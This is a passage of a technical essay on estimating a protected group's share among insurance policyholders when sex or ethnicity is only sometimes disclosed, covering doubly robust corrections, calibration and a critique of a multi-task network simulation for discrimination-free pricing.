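and at the maximum the derivative with respect to each coefficient is zero. For the intercept, that derivative is $\sum_i R_i(A_i - \hat p(X_i))$, and setting it to zero gives the balance property. Wüthrich (2021), in *The balance property in neural network modelling*, stresses that this is a fact about the fitting procedure, which holds even if the model is completely wrong.

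The other coefficients give similar equations, $\sum_i R_i X_{ij}(A_i - \hat p(X_i)) = 0$. If covariate $j$ is 1 for broker customers and 0 for online ones, the equation forces balance among broker customers alone. An ordinary logistic regression that includes the channel therefore predicts exactly 80% and 30%. Actuaries wanted this balance before they had the regression theory. *The Balance Property* (Denuit, Robert and Wüthrich, 2026) traces it to a pricing method by Bailey and by Jung that made the totals match in every row and column of a table of customer categories.

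If the coefficients are penalized, the equations for those coefficients no longer hold. Wüthrich advises leaving the intercept out of the penalty, since otherwise the model may lose overall balance too. Changing the link function, which relates the probability to the weighted sum of covariates, also generally breaks balance, as in probit regression.

Neural networks usually lose balance for another reason. Analysts often stop training before the derivatives reach zero, to keep the network from fitting noise. Wüthrich (2020) identified the problem for insurance prices in *Bias regularization in neural network models for general insurance pricing*, and measured it on French motor insurance in the 2021 paper. He trained a network with three hidden layers on 610,212 policies to predict whether a policy had at least one claim. The observed rate was 5.007%, but the mean prediction ranged from 4.5%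 to 5.6% over 50 runs that differed only in their random starting values. In the three runs tabulated in the paper, the network still predicted individual claims better than logistic regression did on policies held back for testing. An analyst who picks a model by its accuracy on individuals could therefore get a less accurate total.

Boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, can have the same fault. *Autocalibration and Tweedie-dominance for Insurance Pricing with Machine Learning* (2021) reports that the predictions from boosting and neural networks generally summed to well below the total of claims, even on the training data.

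Wüthrich repairs this by freezing the network's last hidden layer, treating its outputs as covariates, and fitting an ordinary logistic regression on them. This restored the overall rate of 5.007% in each of the three tabulated runs and slightly improved accuracy on the test policies. Penalizing the network during training for missing the overall rate worked less well. The strongest penalty brought the mean to 5.012% but made the network less accurate than plain logistic regression.

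Simpler repairs are common. *From Chain-Ladder to Individual Claims Reserving* (2026) and *One-Shot Individual Claims Reserving* (2026) multiply all of a network's predictions by one factor so that the totals agree. Shifting the intercept is safer for probabilities, because a factor above one can push a prediction past 100%.

Two papers from 2026 compare repairs for regressions whose link function breaks the balance property. *The Balance Property* (Wüthrich, 2026) compares shifting the intercept (probably the industry standard), assuming a different distribution to suit the link, and maximizing the likelihood with balance as a constraint. The constrained fit is the most accurate of the three in large samples. Two months later, Denuit and colleagues added a method that spreads the discrepancy over the predictions in proportion to their estimated variances. For a yes-or-no attribute, predictions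 near 50% would move most. Denuit and colleagues show that this method beats the constrained fit on one average measure of distance from the true model, partly because it can leave the original family of models.

These refinements matter for pricing individuals. For a group share, they all remove the average error on the complete records, which the analyst could see anyway, but none is designed to correct error related to disclosure.

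### What a calibration check can catch

Calibration is a stricter test than balance, because it implies that the overall mean is right, while a model can get the overall mean right without being calibrated. *Assessing model calibration with boosting trees* (2026) calls this property auto-calibration to distinguish it from strong calibration, where the prediction is correct for every combination of covariates.

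On the insurer's complete records, the shrunk model fails the test for auto-calibration, because 80% of the people to whom it assigns a 60% probability belong to the group. The model without the channel passes because it assigns everyone the group's observed share as their probability. The test therefore detects only the smaller of the two errors. Comparing predictions with outcomes separately for broker and online customers would reveal both errors, but this is possible only if the channel is recorded.

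The covariance in the bias formula is zero among people who share the same observation probability $e(x)$, so a model with balance in every such group gives the right share. An analyst can estimate $e(x)$, sort the complete records into bands of similar estimates, and look for bands where the predictions are too high or too low. *Balance and Fairness through Multicalibration in Nonlife Insurance Pricing* (2026) describes a matching repair that replaces each prediction with the average outcome among people who have the same prediction and belong to the same group. For estimating a share, the relevant groups are the bands of $e(x)$.

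Pampari and Ermon (2020), in *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift*, use an artificial example to show that a classifier recalibrated on source data can be badly miscalibrated in the target population. After they recalibrated a misspecified classifier, the right fraction of source points with predictions of 70% to 80% were positive, but nearly all target points with those predictions were positive. They recommend recalibrating with weights equal to the ratio of the target density to the source density. When the source is the complete records and the target is the portfolio, these are the inverse-probability weights up to a constant. Recalibrating the model that omits the channel with these weights would raise every customer's prediction from 36.25% to 45%, which gives the correct share even though the prediction is wrong for every customer.

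### Dropping or coarsening covariates

Covariate shift no longer held once the channel was left out. Coarsening a covariate can have the same effect, and Tasche's 2022 threshold example shows how large the resulting error can be.

In the source population, 30% of people belong to the group. The covariate is normally distributed with mean 1.5 among members and mean 0 among everyone else, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. Bayes' rule gives

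$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(1.97 - 1.5x)},$$

so a person with $x = 1$ has a 38% chance of being a member and a person with $x = 3$ has a 93% chance. The target population has the same $p(x)$ but higher values of the covariate, with a mean of 2.5 and a variance of 1.47. Averaging $p(x)$ over the target gives the true share, about 76%.

Now suppose the analyst records only whether the covariate is above 0.75. In the source, 59% of people above the cut-off are members, and 11% of those below it. About 93% of the target population is above it, so the estimate is 0.93 × 59% + 0.07 × 11%, or about 56%, which is 20 points too low. Tasche plots the estimate for a range of cut-offs, and none reaches the true share; the best gives about 65%.

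Tasche's theorem states when a reduced set of covariates $T(x)$ is safe. Covariate shift survives the reduction for every target population that the source covers if and only if

$$P(A = 1 \mid T(X) = T(x)) = P(A = 1 \mid X = x).$$

Statisticians then call $T$ sufficient, because the full covariates add no information about membership once $T$ is known. No weaker condition is enough, because the target could consist only of people in the source who have one particular combination of covariates. If the probabilities given $T$ hold for every such target, the discarded detail cannot affect membership. A single yes-or-no split of a continuous covariate is never sufficient if the covariate is related to membership, because the true probability takes more than two values.

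This condition is demanding because it protects against every possible pattern of disclosure, while an insurer faces only one. For a fixed target, Tasche showed in 2023 that it is enough for the weights to be unrelated to membership among source records with the same retained covariates. In the insurer's data, with no covariate retained, the average inverse-probability weight is 5.2 for known members and 3.6 for known non-members, so dropping the channel fails even this weaker test. An analyst can run the test before simplifying a model, but only if the channel was recorded.

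The true probability $p(x)$ is itself sufficient, so one number per person can be enough. To avoid estimating $p(x)$ directly, Tasche suggests training many classifiers, each to decide whether a person's probability exceeds a different threshold, and averaging the fractions of the portfolio that they select. This works because averaging the fraction of people above the threshold over all thresholds gives $E[p(X)]$. Nobody had tested the method thoroughly when Tasche proposed it.

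Other kinds of shift are easier to correct. If only the attribute affects disclosure, each group's covariates have the same distribution in the complete records as in the portfolio, and only the group's share differs. Tasche notes that this remains true when covariates are dropped, so a simple correction based on a classifier's error rates works. This correction would be wrong under covariate shift, and an analyst cannot tell from the data alone which of the two shifts is present.

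### Extrapolation where overlap is thin

Errors in the attribute model tend to be largest for people who rarely disclose, because few of their records are available for fitting. These people also make up much of the missing part of the portfolio. Low $e$ and large $\delta$ therefore tend to coincide, and if the errors mostly have the same sign, the bias formula gives a large bias.

Suppose that women make up 50% of an insurer's customers at age 30 and 60% at age 50, and that hardly anyone older has disclosed their sex. A logistic regression on age extends the trend and predicts 73% at age 80. The complete records include too few people of that age to check this figure. A flexible model may give a different answer, with no better evidence for it.

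A good fit on the complete records is little evidence that predictions for the other records are unbiased. Kang and Schafer (2007), in *Rejoinder*, discuss an example by the statistician Zhiqiang Tan in which a linear model explained about 99% of the variance among respondents. Its predictions for nonrespondents were still biased, because the true values departed from the line in the region where few people responded. Kang and Schafer found the problem by plotting the residuals against the estimated response probabilities, and adding a flexible function of those probabilities to the regression largely removed the bias. Both steps relied on having some respondents in that region, so neither is possible where nobody discloses the attribute.

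### The doubly robust correction

Instead of revising the attribute model, an analyst can estimate its average error and subtract it. The complete records show how far the predictions are from the truth, and weighting those residuals by $1/\hat e(x)$ makes them represent the portfolio:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \hat p(X_i) \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{R_i\,(A_i - \hat p(X_i))}{\hat e(X_i)}.$$

For people with covariates $x$, the second term averages $-\delta(x)\,e(x)/\hat e(x)$ under MAR. Adding it to the error $\delta(x)$ of the first term gives the bias of the whole estimate:

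$$E\!\left[\delta(X)\left(1 - \frac{e(X)}{\hat e(X)}\right)\right].$$

This is zero if either the attribute model is right, because then $\delta = 0$, or the observation probabilities are right, because then the bracket is zero. Statisticians call such an estimate doubly robust. Kang and Schafer credit the formula to survey work by Cassel, Särndal and Wretman in 1976, and a more general version to Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao in 1994.

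Apply it to the shrunk model. Among the brokers' complete records there are 240 members where the model predicts 180, a residual of +60. Online there are 630 where it predicts 690, a residual of −60. With the true observation probabilities, the correction is

$$\frac{1}{10{,}000}\left(\frac{60}{0.1} - \frac{60}{0.3}\right) = \frac{600 - 200}{10{,}000} = 4 \text{ points},$$

which restores the share from 41% to 45%. If the analyst instead gives everyone the average observation probability of 0.24, the residuals cancel and the estimate stays at 41%. For a model with the balance property, a constant $\hat e$ never changes anything.

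When both models are wrong, the correction can reduce the error or increase it. Suppose the analyst puts the brokers' observation probability at 15% instead of 10% and adjusts the online figure to keep the average at 24%. The estimate is then 42.8%, which is better than no correction. If the analyst puts it at 2%, the brokers' 60 extra members count as 3,000 and the estimate rises to 69%, which is 24 points too high. Without correction, it was four points too low.

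Other estimates are doubly robust too. One option is to fit the attribute model with weights of $1/\hat e(x)$ and average its predictions. The intercept makes the weighted residuals sum to zero, so the correction is zero. Another is to add indicators for bands of $\hat e(x)$ to the attribute model, which makes the residuals sum to zero within each band. Both keep a logistic model's estimated share between 0 and 100%, while the formula above can give a share outside that range.

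### Two slightly wrong models

Analysts rarely have a model that is exactly right, so it matters more how doubly robust estimates behave when both models are a little wrong. Kang and Schafer tested this in a simulation, which they expected to show the benefits of using two models.

Each simulated person has four independent standard normal covariates, $z_1$ to $z_4$. The outcome is a number, not group membership:

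$$y = 210 + 27.4z_1 + 13.7z_2 + 13.7z_3 + 13.7z_4 + \text{noise},$$

where the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The log-odds of observing $y$ are $-z_1 + 0.5z_2 - 0.25z_3 - 0.1z_4$, so half the outcomes are missing on average. The true mean is 210, but the observed outcomes average 200 and the missing ones 220.

The analyst sees only four transformed versions of the $z$ values, such as $\exp(z_1/2)$. These contain the same information, so the data remain MAR, but a linear model of the outcome and a logistic model of the response are both slightly wrong, although neither looks wrong. In one sample of 200, the linear model explained 81% of the variance, and the usual plots showed no obvious problem. The fitted values from each wrong model had a correlation of about 0.9 with those from the corresponding correct model.

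The table gives results over 1,000 samples of 1,000 people each when both models are wrong. The root-mean-square error gives more weight to large errors, while the median absolute error does not depend on how large the worst errors are.

| Method | Bias | Root-mean-square error | Median absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged regression predictions | −0.84 | 1.72 | 1.15 |
| Inverse-probability weighting | 5.05 | 12.10 | 2.80 |
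| Doubly robust correction | −21.03 | 157.21 | 5.32 |
| Regression fitted with weights | −2.99 | 3.33 | 2.98 |
| Regression with bands of response probability | −1.49 | 2.10 | 1.56 |

Simple averaging removed more than 90% of the ten-point bias in the observed mean. No doubly robust method did better, and the standard correction did far worse. The standard correction's root-mean-square error rose from 13 with samples of 200 people to 157 with samples of 1,000. A few tiny estimated probabilities caused most of the error. One doubly robust method that uses $1/\hat e(x)$ as a covariate had an average error of −7,527 for a variable with a mean of 210.

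When either model was right, the standard correction had almost no bias, in line with the theory. Kang and Schafer concluded that, in some settings at least, "two wrong models are not better than one". They did not recommend using regression alone in every case. Regression's bias was small, but in samples of 1,000 it was still more than half a standard error, enough to start making confidence intervals unreliable.

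The sharpest of the four replies the journal published was *Comment*, by Robins, Sued and colleagues (2007). They argued that the example was unusually favorable to regression, whether through luck or "cherry-picking", and tested this by reversing which outcomes were missing. With the same population and covariates, regression now had a larger bias and mean squared error than every doubly robust method they considered. They had warned in 2000 that doubly robust estimates can be erratic when the weights are highly variable, as they were in this example. In one simulated sample of 1,000, a person with an observed outcome had an estimated response probability below 1 in 17,000. If the outcome had been yes or no, and that person's had been yes, simple weighting would have estimated the share at more than 1,700%.

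Robins and colleagues also showed that averaged regression predictions are doubly robust in a limited sense. The fitting equations make the residuals on the complete records sum to zero when multiplied by any covariate in the model. If $1/e(x)$ is a weighted sum of those covariates, the residuals weighted by $1/e(x)$ also sum to zero, and the averaged predictions give the right mean even if the outcome model is wrong. This result also holds for logistic regression. It explains why including a covariate that predicts disclosure can protect an estimated share from bias even when the model gets that covariate's effect on membership wrong.

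In their rejoinder, Kang and Schafer denied choosing a favourable example and explained regression's small bias. For nonrespondents, the linear model's predictions were too low in the middle of the range and too high at the ends, but these errors largely cancelled. The true values exceeded the predictions by 1.68 on average among nonrespondents and by exactly zero among respondents. Half the outcomes were missing, so the bias was −0.5 × 1.68 = −0.84. This is the same calculation as for the insurer's blanks. In the reversed version, the errors no longer cancelled.

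In another reply, *Comment*, Tsiatis and Davidian (2007) suggested a compromise that uses weighting where response probabilities are moderate and relies on regression where they are small. Kang and Schafer liked this idea. Ridgeway and McCaffrey made the outcome also depend on an interaction between two covariates, and doubly robust methods then clearly beat the plain regression. Kang and Schafer answered that the interaction was obvious in every sample they examined, and that adding it to the regression almost removed the bias.

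I think the exchange is about how much checking to expect from the analyst. For a group share, residuals are at most 1 but weights have no upper limit, so the doubly robust correction is a reasonable default when the smallest estimated observation probabilities are around 10%, but dangerous when they are near zero. For highly variable weights, Robins and colleagues advised either making no inference about the mean or varying both models and reporting how much the estimate changes.

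### Prediction-powered inference

Machine-learning researchers use a closely related correction under the name prediction-powered inference. The analyst starts with any predictive model, often one that somebody else built from other data, and averages its predictions over everyone. The analyst then adds the mean residual among the $m$ people whose true label is known:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \hat p(X_i) + \frac{1}{m}\sum_i R_i\,(A_i - \hat p(X_i)).$$

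This is the doubly robust formula with a constant observation probability of $m/n$. If the labelled people are a random sample, the constant is correct, and the estimate is right in large samples no matter how bad the model is. A better model makes the residuals smaller and the confidence interval narrower.

With voluntary disclosure, the equal weights are a mistake. Suppose the insurer buys a model that predicts 60% for brokers and 40% for online customers. Its average over the portfolio is 46%, only a point too high. Among the complete records, though, it predicts 1,020 members where there are 870, so the equal-weight correction subtracts 150/2,400 = 6.25 points and leaves 39.75%. The correction has made a nearly correct estimate much worse. When labelling is non-uniform, each residual needs a weight of $1/e(x)$, which here gives

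$$46\% + \frac{1}{10{,}000}\left(\frac{60}{0.1} - \frac{210}{0.3}\right) = 46\% - 1\% = 45\%.$$

The method is most useful when the organisation can choose whom to label. If the insurer picks 500 customers at random and establishes the attribute for all of them, it knows the observation probabilities by design and doesn't have to model disclosure. The bought model would reduce the standard error only from about 2.2 points to 2.1, because the channel is a weak predictor of any one person's membership. The insurer could also sample some customers more heavily, such as those whose membership is hardest to predict, and weight by the probabilities it chose. But if some of the selected customers refuse to answer, the probabilities are no longer known, and the estimate again depends on a model of who discloses.

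## Simulation: an insurance portfolio with the sex of some policyholders removed

Lindholm, Richman, Wüthrich and a colleague (2023), in *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices*, tested the averaged-prediction estimate on a portfolio whose true share of women they knew. They simulated 100,000 insurance policies, deleted the sex of most policyholders, and trained a neural network to price the policies and predict each policyholder's sex. Averaging the predictions of sex over the portfolio estimates the share of women. They estimated this share only because they needed it as a weight in a pricing formula.

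### The discrimination-free price

An insurer that may not price by sex can simply leave sex out of its model. Write $\mu(x, \text{woman})$ and $\mu(x, \text{man})$ for the expected claims of a woman and a man with covariates $x$, and let $p(x)$ be the probability that such a person is a woman. Without sex in the model, the price is

$$\mu(x) = p(x)\,\mu(x, \text{woman}) + (1 - p(x))\,\mu(x, \text{man}).$$

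Actuaries call this the unawareness price. It still depends on sex through $p(x)$, an effect known as proxy discrimination. If most smokers are women and women claim more than men, smokers pay extra partly because they smoke and partly because they are probably women.

Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, replaced $p(x)$ with one weight $s$ for everybody:

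$$\mu^*(x) = s\,\mu(x, \text{woman}) + (1 - s)\,\mu(x, \text{man}).$$

The usual choice for $s$ is the share of women in the portfolio. In the small health insurance example, women make up 85% of smokers but 45% of the whole portfolio. The unawareness price is 0.229 claims for a smoker and 0.176 for a non-smoker. The discrimination-free prices are 0.200 and 0.184, so the surcharge for smoking falls by more than two thirds.

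Using the same weight for everyone removes the proxy effect, whatever the weight is. An insurer that gets the share of women wrong therefore charges the wrong amounts but doesn't bring proxy discrimination back. The insurer could also choose the weight to make the prices match total claims. In the example, using the true share of women, 44.8%, as the weight gives prices that add up to 110.77 claims, while the portfolio had 112. Lindholm and colleagues show that a weight of 48.3% closes the gap. Finding that weight requires the two claims models and everyone's covariates, but not the group share. With more than two groups, many sets of weights give the right total, so the insurer needs some other way to choose among them.

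### A network that uses records without the attribute

The formula needs separate claims models for women and men, and an insurer can fit those directly only on policyholders whose sex it knows. Doing so leaves out everyone else's claims data. The multi-task network of Lindholm and colleagues uses those records too, by training on several tasks at once.

It consists of two neural networks side by side, and neither takes sex as an input. One outputs the expected claims $\hat\mu(x, \text{woman})$ and $\hat\mu(x, \text{man})$. The other is the attribute model and outputs $\hat p(x)$. Combining the outputs gives an estimated unawareness price $\hat\mu(x)$. If $Y_i$ is the number of claims by policyholder $i$, training minimises

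$$\sum_i \Big[ R_i\,L\big(Y_i,\, \hat\mu(X_i, A_i)\big) + R_i\,L_p\big(A_i,\, \hat p(X_i)\big) + L\big(Y_i,\, \hat\mu(X_i)\big) \Big],$$

where $A_i$ is the policyholder's sex and $R_i$ is 1 if the insurer knows it.

- The claims loss $L(Y_i, \hat\mu(X_i, A_i))$ compares a person's claims with the prediction for their recorded sex. It uses complete records only.
- The attribute loss $L_p$ compares the recorded sex with $\hat p(X_i)$. It also uses complete records only, and it is the same log-likelihood that logistic regression maximises, with the sign reversed.
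- The unawareness loss $L(Y_i, \hat\mu(X_i))$ compares a person's claims with the price that ignores sex. It uses every record, including those without the attribute.

The unawareness loss links the two networks. If policyholders whose sex is missing claim the way women do, training raises their $\hat p(x)$. This signal is weak in the simulation. Even if the insurer knew the expected claims of both sexes exactly, it would need the claims of about 30 non-smokers aged 30 to learn as much about the proportion of women among them as it would from one recorded sex. At age 50, where women and men claim at nearly the same rate, it would need about 1,400. The records without the attribute therefore help the claims models much more than they help the attribute model.

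After training, the averaged-prediction estimate of the share of women, $\hat s$, is the mean of $\hat p(x)$ over the portfolio (equation 25 in the journal version). Training does not guarantee the balance property, because it stops early and the unawareness loss also affects $\hat p(x)$.

### The simulated portfolio

Each simulated policyholder has an age from 15 to 80, a smoking status and a sex. Women make up 45% of the population and smokers 30%. Among smokers, 80% are women, so 30% of non-smokers are women. These proportions match those in the broker example, with smokers in place of broker customers. Age is unrelated to sex and smoking, so the true $p(x)$ takes only two values, 0.8 and 0.3. By chance, 45.05% of the 100,000 simulated policyholders were women.

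The number of claims follows a Poisson distribution, with a mean that is the sum of three parts:

- 0.223 for women aged 20 to 40 and men aged 60 or over, and practically zero for everyone else
- $\exp(-2 + 0.004\,\text{age} + 0.1\,\text{smoker} + 0.2\,\text{woman})$
- $\exp(-2 + 0.01\,\text{age})$

Smoking itself has little effect on expected claims. At age 30, it raises a woman's expected claims from 0.592 to 0.612 and a man's from 0.335 to 0.351. The unawareness price at that age is 0.412 for non-smokers and 0.560 for smokers, a surcharge of 36%, nearly all of it because smokers are mostly women. The discrimination-free prices are 0.451 and 0.469, a surcharge of 4%.

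### Labels removed completely at random

Lindholm and colleagues first deleted each policyholder's sex with a probability that was the same for everyone, and they varied that probability from 10% to 90%. They averaged the predictions of ten networks that differed only in the randomness of training.

| Labels removed | Complete-record share | Averaged-prediction estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45.1% | 45.0% |
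| 20% | 45.2% | 45.2% |
| 30% | 45.4% | 45.4% |
| 40% | 45.5% | 45.5% |
| 50% | 44.6% | 44.7% |
| 60% | 44.5% | 44.5% |
| 70% | 44.3% | 44.3% |
| 80% | 44.5% | 44.8% |
| 90% | 44.8% | 45.8% |

The sex values here are missing completely at random (MCAR), so the share among complete records is unbiased. Averaging the predicted probabilities can only correct for complete records that happen to include slightly too many or too few smokers. With 10,000 labels left, this would reduce the standard error only from about 0.47 to 0.42 percentage points.

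At 90% removal, averaging did worse than the complete-record share, missing the true share by about 0.75 percentage points compared with 0.25. Correcting for the number of smokers should typically move the estimate by about 0.2 points at this removal rate, but the network moved it by 1 point. The most likely cause is that the network lacked the balance property and predicted slightly too many women even on the complete records. Using the observed proportions of women among smokers and non-smokers instead of the network's predictions would have avoided this.

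The complete-record shares vary more than they should if labels were removed at random. When 30,000 of 100,000 labels remain, the share of women among them should usually be within about a quarter of a point of 45.05%. The reported share was 0.75 points too low, and at every removal rate from 30% to 70% the gap was around three standard errors. Perhaps the shares come from a smaller subset of the policies, such as the fifth the actuaries set aside to decide when to stop training. Whatever the cause, differences of half a point in these tables mean little.

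### More labels removed among young smokers

The more useful test removes the recorded sex of 70% of policyholders across the portfolio, then raises that rate to 80% or 90% among smokers aged 45 or under, 79.9% of whom are women.

| Labels removed among young smokers | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete-record share | 44.3% | 42.4% | 40.3% |
| Averaged-prediction estimate | 44.3% | 45.0% | 44.9% |

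The complete-record share falls because most of the extra missing labels are women's, while the averaged-prediction estimate stays close to 45%. The bias formula predicts a fall of about this size. If young smokers are 15% of the portfolio and 90% of them lose their labels, the observation probability averages 0.27 and its covariance with $p(x)$ is −0.0105. The bias is then −0.0105/0.27, or −3.9 points, which puts the expected complete-record share at 41.1%. The reported 40.3% is lower, in line with the unusually low starting value of 44.3%.

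Averaging removed essentially all of this bias, as expected in theory when the attribute model has the right covariates. However, the match slightly overstates the method's accuracy. Deleting more labels cannot make the data more informative, so the apparent improvement from 44.3% to 45.0% must come from chance, in the removal or in the training.

### The wrong label and the wrong removal rates

Lindholm and colleagues label the columns with extra removal "not missing at random". By the standard definitions, these data are missing at random (MAR), because the chance that sex is missing depends only on age and smoking, which are both inputs to the network. The column they call "missing at random" is missing completely at random (MCAR). Because their conclusion refers to good performance "when data are not missing at random", a reader could wrongly infer that the method works when people withhold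 their sex because of their sex.

The simulation does not test the case where missingness depends on sex itself, and the method would have failed such a test. Suppose sex were missing for 80% of women and 70% of men, regardless of whether they smoked. The share of women among complete records would be 35.3%. The fitted probability of being a woman would be 72.7% for smokers instead of 80%, and 22.2% for non-smokers instead of 30%. Averaging these probabilities over all policyholders gives 37.4%, which removes only about a fifth of the error.

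The paper also gives the wrong overall removal rates, 78% and 86%, for the two cases with extra removal. Only 30% of policyholders smoke, so raising the removal rate for young smokers from 70% to 90% can lift the overall rate to 76% at most. To reach 78% and 86%, young smokers would have to make up 80% of the portfolio. Women make up 80% of young smokers, so the calculation may have used that figure by mistake.

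The reported shares allow a rough correction of the overall removal rates. If the starting share is 44.3%, the falls to 42.4% and 40.3% both imply that young smokers are about 15% of the portfolio, which gives overall removal rates of about 71.5% and 73%. If the starting share is the true 45%, the group is nearer 20% of the portfolio and the rates are about 72% and 74%. The error doesn't affect the estimated shares, but it greatly overstates how much data was missing. A few extra percentage points of missing data, concentrated among young smokers, lowered the complete-record share by four points.

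### Errors in the prices

Lindholm and colleagues compared the multi-task network with an ordinary network that takes sex as an input and trains on the complete records only. They measured how far each network's discrimination-free prices were from the true ones with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a true price $\lambda$ and an estimated price $\mu$ under the Poisson distribution, this is

$$\mu - \lambda - \lambda \log(\mu/\lambda),$$

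averaged over the portfolio. It is zero when every price is right, and for small errors it is close to $(\mu - \lambda)^2/2\lambda$.

| Divergence from the true prices (thousandths) | No labels removed | 70% removed everywhere | 80% among young smokers | 90% among young smokers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.175 | 0.553 | 0.815 | 0.931 |
| Multi-task network | 0.232 | 0.304 | 0.370 | 0.375 |

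For a policyholder with expected claims of 0.45, a divergence of 0.931 thousandths corresponds to a price error of about 6%, and a divergence of 0.375 thousandths to about 4%. The ordinary network did slightly better when every policyholder's sex was recorded. When sex was removed at random, the multi-task network did better once fewer than half of the policyholders had a recorded sex. Lindholm and colleagues also tried smaller networks with sex removed for 80% of policyholders, in case the ordinary network was too big for the remaining data, and the multi-task network still did better.

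These errors are weak evidence about the benefit of a better share, because the networks differed in both their weights and their claims models. In the cases with extra removal, the ordinary network used the biased complete-record share as its weight, while the multi-task network used its own averaged estimate. At 70% removal everywhere, both used 44.3%, and the multi-task network already had much smaller errors. With perfect claims models, a share of 40.3% would produce a divergence of at most 0.17 thousandths at any age. Lindholm and colleagues report that the multi-task network would still have been more accurate with the same biased shares. Most of its advantage therefore probably comes from using the claims of people whose sex is missing.

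### What a wrong share does to one price

The effect of the share on its own is easy to calculate. If the insurer uses $\hat s$ instead of $s$ and everything else is right, the price for covariates $x$ changes by

$$(\hat s - s)\big(\mu(x, \text{woman}) - \mu(x, \text{man})\big).$$

The error is large only where women and men have very different expected claims. The table shows the formula's results for non-smokers of three ages, using the simulation's true claim rates and the complete-record share of 40.3%.

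| Age | Expected claims, woman | Expected claims, man | Price with 45% women | Price with 40.3% women | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.592 | 0.335 | 0.451 | 0.439 | −2.7% |
| 50 | 0.425 | 0.388 | 0.405 | 0.403 | −0.4% |
| 70 | 0.491 | 0.675 | 0.592 | 0.601 | +1.5% |

If an insurer underestimates the share of women, it sets every price too close to men's claims. Young adults then pay too little, because young women claim more than young men, and older people pay too much, because older men claim more than older women. These errors partly cancel across the portfolio, so an insurer that checked only its total premium could miss them.

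When sex is removed at random, the two shares differ by at most one percentage point, and the choice between them hardly affects prices, as Lindholm and colleagues remark. A one-point error changes the price at age 30 by about 0.6%. An error of four or five points has an effect more like that of a small rating factor such as smoking, which adds only 4% to the discrimination-free price at that age.

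### What the simulation leaves untested

The simulation uses one pattern of selective removal, at two strengths. Each setting has a single portfolio and a single random draw of which labels are missing, so the simulation cannot show how much the averaged estimate varies between data sets. At least 10% of every kind of policyholder keep their labels, so the overlap condition always holds.

The attribute model is also easy to fit, because it has two covariates and only one of them, which takes two values, matters. Lindholm and colleagues never fitted a deliberately wrong attribute model, but we can work out its effect from the simulation's design. Suppose half the portfolio is 45 or under, sex is recorded for 10% of young smokers and 30% of everyone else, and the insurer's file contains age but not smoking. Among the over-45s, the fitted probability of being a woman is 45%, which is right.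 Among younger people it is 36.25%, as in the broker example, because the recording rates for smokers and non-smokers are the same as there. Averaging the two gives 40.6%. This is worse than the 41.1% expected from dropping people whose sex is missing, because averaging gives younger people their full weight in the portfolio but uses a probability for them that is too low.

Lindholm and colleagues added a real motor portfolio after the 2022 preprint. It covers 165,511 policy-years and 41,608 claims. The insurer recorded each policyholder's ethnicity under one of five codes, which the paper does not identify. One group had 36.5 claims per 100 policy-years, while the other four had between 23 and 26. The attribute models could use 19 covariates, which makes this setting much more realistic.

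But the actuaries only removed ethnicity completely at random, from 10%, 50% or 90% of policies, and they compared prices, not group shares. With 90% of labels removed, the multi-task network's prices were clearly closer to the full-data prices than the ordinary network's were, but with 10% removed, the ordinary network's were closer. The motor results therefore support using the multi-task network for pricing when few labels are available, but they don't show that averaging corrects a biased share in real data.

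The smallest ethnic group in that portfolio has only 3,925 policy-years, and removing 90% of the labels leaves about 390 labeled. Lindholm and colleagues warn that their network can help when a group is scarce in the training data because its labels are missing, but not when the group itself is small, such as elderly women who smoke. In their earlier paper, they describe an extreme case in which education is a covariate and some policyholders attended a girls' college. Nobody can observe what a man with that education would claim, so the discrimination-free price for these policyholders is undefined unless the insurer makes an assumption about such a man or drops the covariate.

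If an insurer obtains labels by offering a discount for disclosing ethnicity, the people who accept may differ from those who decline. Lindholm and colleagues call for further work on this selection bias. They suggest using a separate estimate of the shares, for instance from a survey with randomised questions, to check whether the labelled policyholders are representative.

### Later work

The R code for the simulation is public, so other researchers could rerun it with missingness that depends on sex or with a covariate left out of the attribute model. *A scalable toolbox for exposing indirect discrimination in insurance rates* (2025), a more recent paper on a related problem, lets insurers monitor their portfolios for unfair prices, but requires the protected attribute to be available for the assessment.

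*Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (Zhang, Liu and Shi, 2025) uses the same proportions as the simulated portfolio for 5,000 policyholders. Women make up 45% of the policyholders and 80% of the smokers, and 30% of the policyholders smoke. Every policyholder has a recorded sex, but a privacy mechanism has flipped some records at random, leaving 90%, 80% or 70% correct. An outside party holds these records and fits the claims models for the insurer. If that party knows how often the mechanism flips a record, it can reweight the losses to undo the effect of the flips on average.

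When the flip rate is unknown, Zhang and colleagues estimate it from policyholders whose covariates make their sex practically certain. The simulated portfolio has no such people, since even a smoker has only an 80% chance of being a woman. Their error bound also shows that underestimating the proportion of correct records is worse than overestimating it, especially when that proportion is only slightly above one half. The random flips are unrelated to the policyholder's covariates and claims, so the method handles a known kind of error in the labels, but not people choosing whether to report their sex.

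## Experiments with hidden labels: averaging compared with other estimators

Hidden-label experiments use real records, so the attribute model uses messier covariates than the age and smoking status in the simulated insurance portfolio. Part of the data, the labelled set, represents the complete records, and a test set with hidden labels represents the portfolio. The researcher changes the mix of people in one of the two sets before running each method.

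Most of these experiments come from research on quantification, where averaging predicted probabilities is one of several methods and is not highly regarded. Fabris and colleagues call it a weak baseline. Whether that description is fair depends mainly on how the researcher changes the mix of people.

### The rival estimators

The crudest rival is to guess each person's likelier group and count the guesses, which researchers call classify and count.

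Adjusted count corrects that fraction for the classifier's known error rates. Let $c$ be the fraction of the portfolio that the classifier puts in the group. The true positive rate (TPR) is the fraction of real members it labels as members, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the fraction of non-members it labels as members. If the true share is $s$, then $c = s \times \text{TPR} + (1 - s) \times \text{FPR}$, and solving for $s$ gives

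$$s = \frac{c - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}.$$

Suppose an analyst estimates from the complete records that a classifier recognises 70% of women and mistakes 20% of men for women. If the classifier labels 45% of a portfolio as women, the adjusted count puts the share of women at (45 − 20)/(70 − 20), or 50%. A probabilistic version replaces the three percentages with average predicted probabilities.

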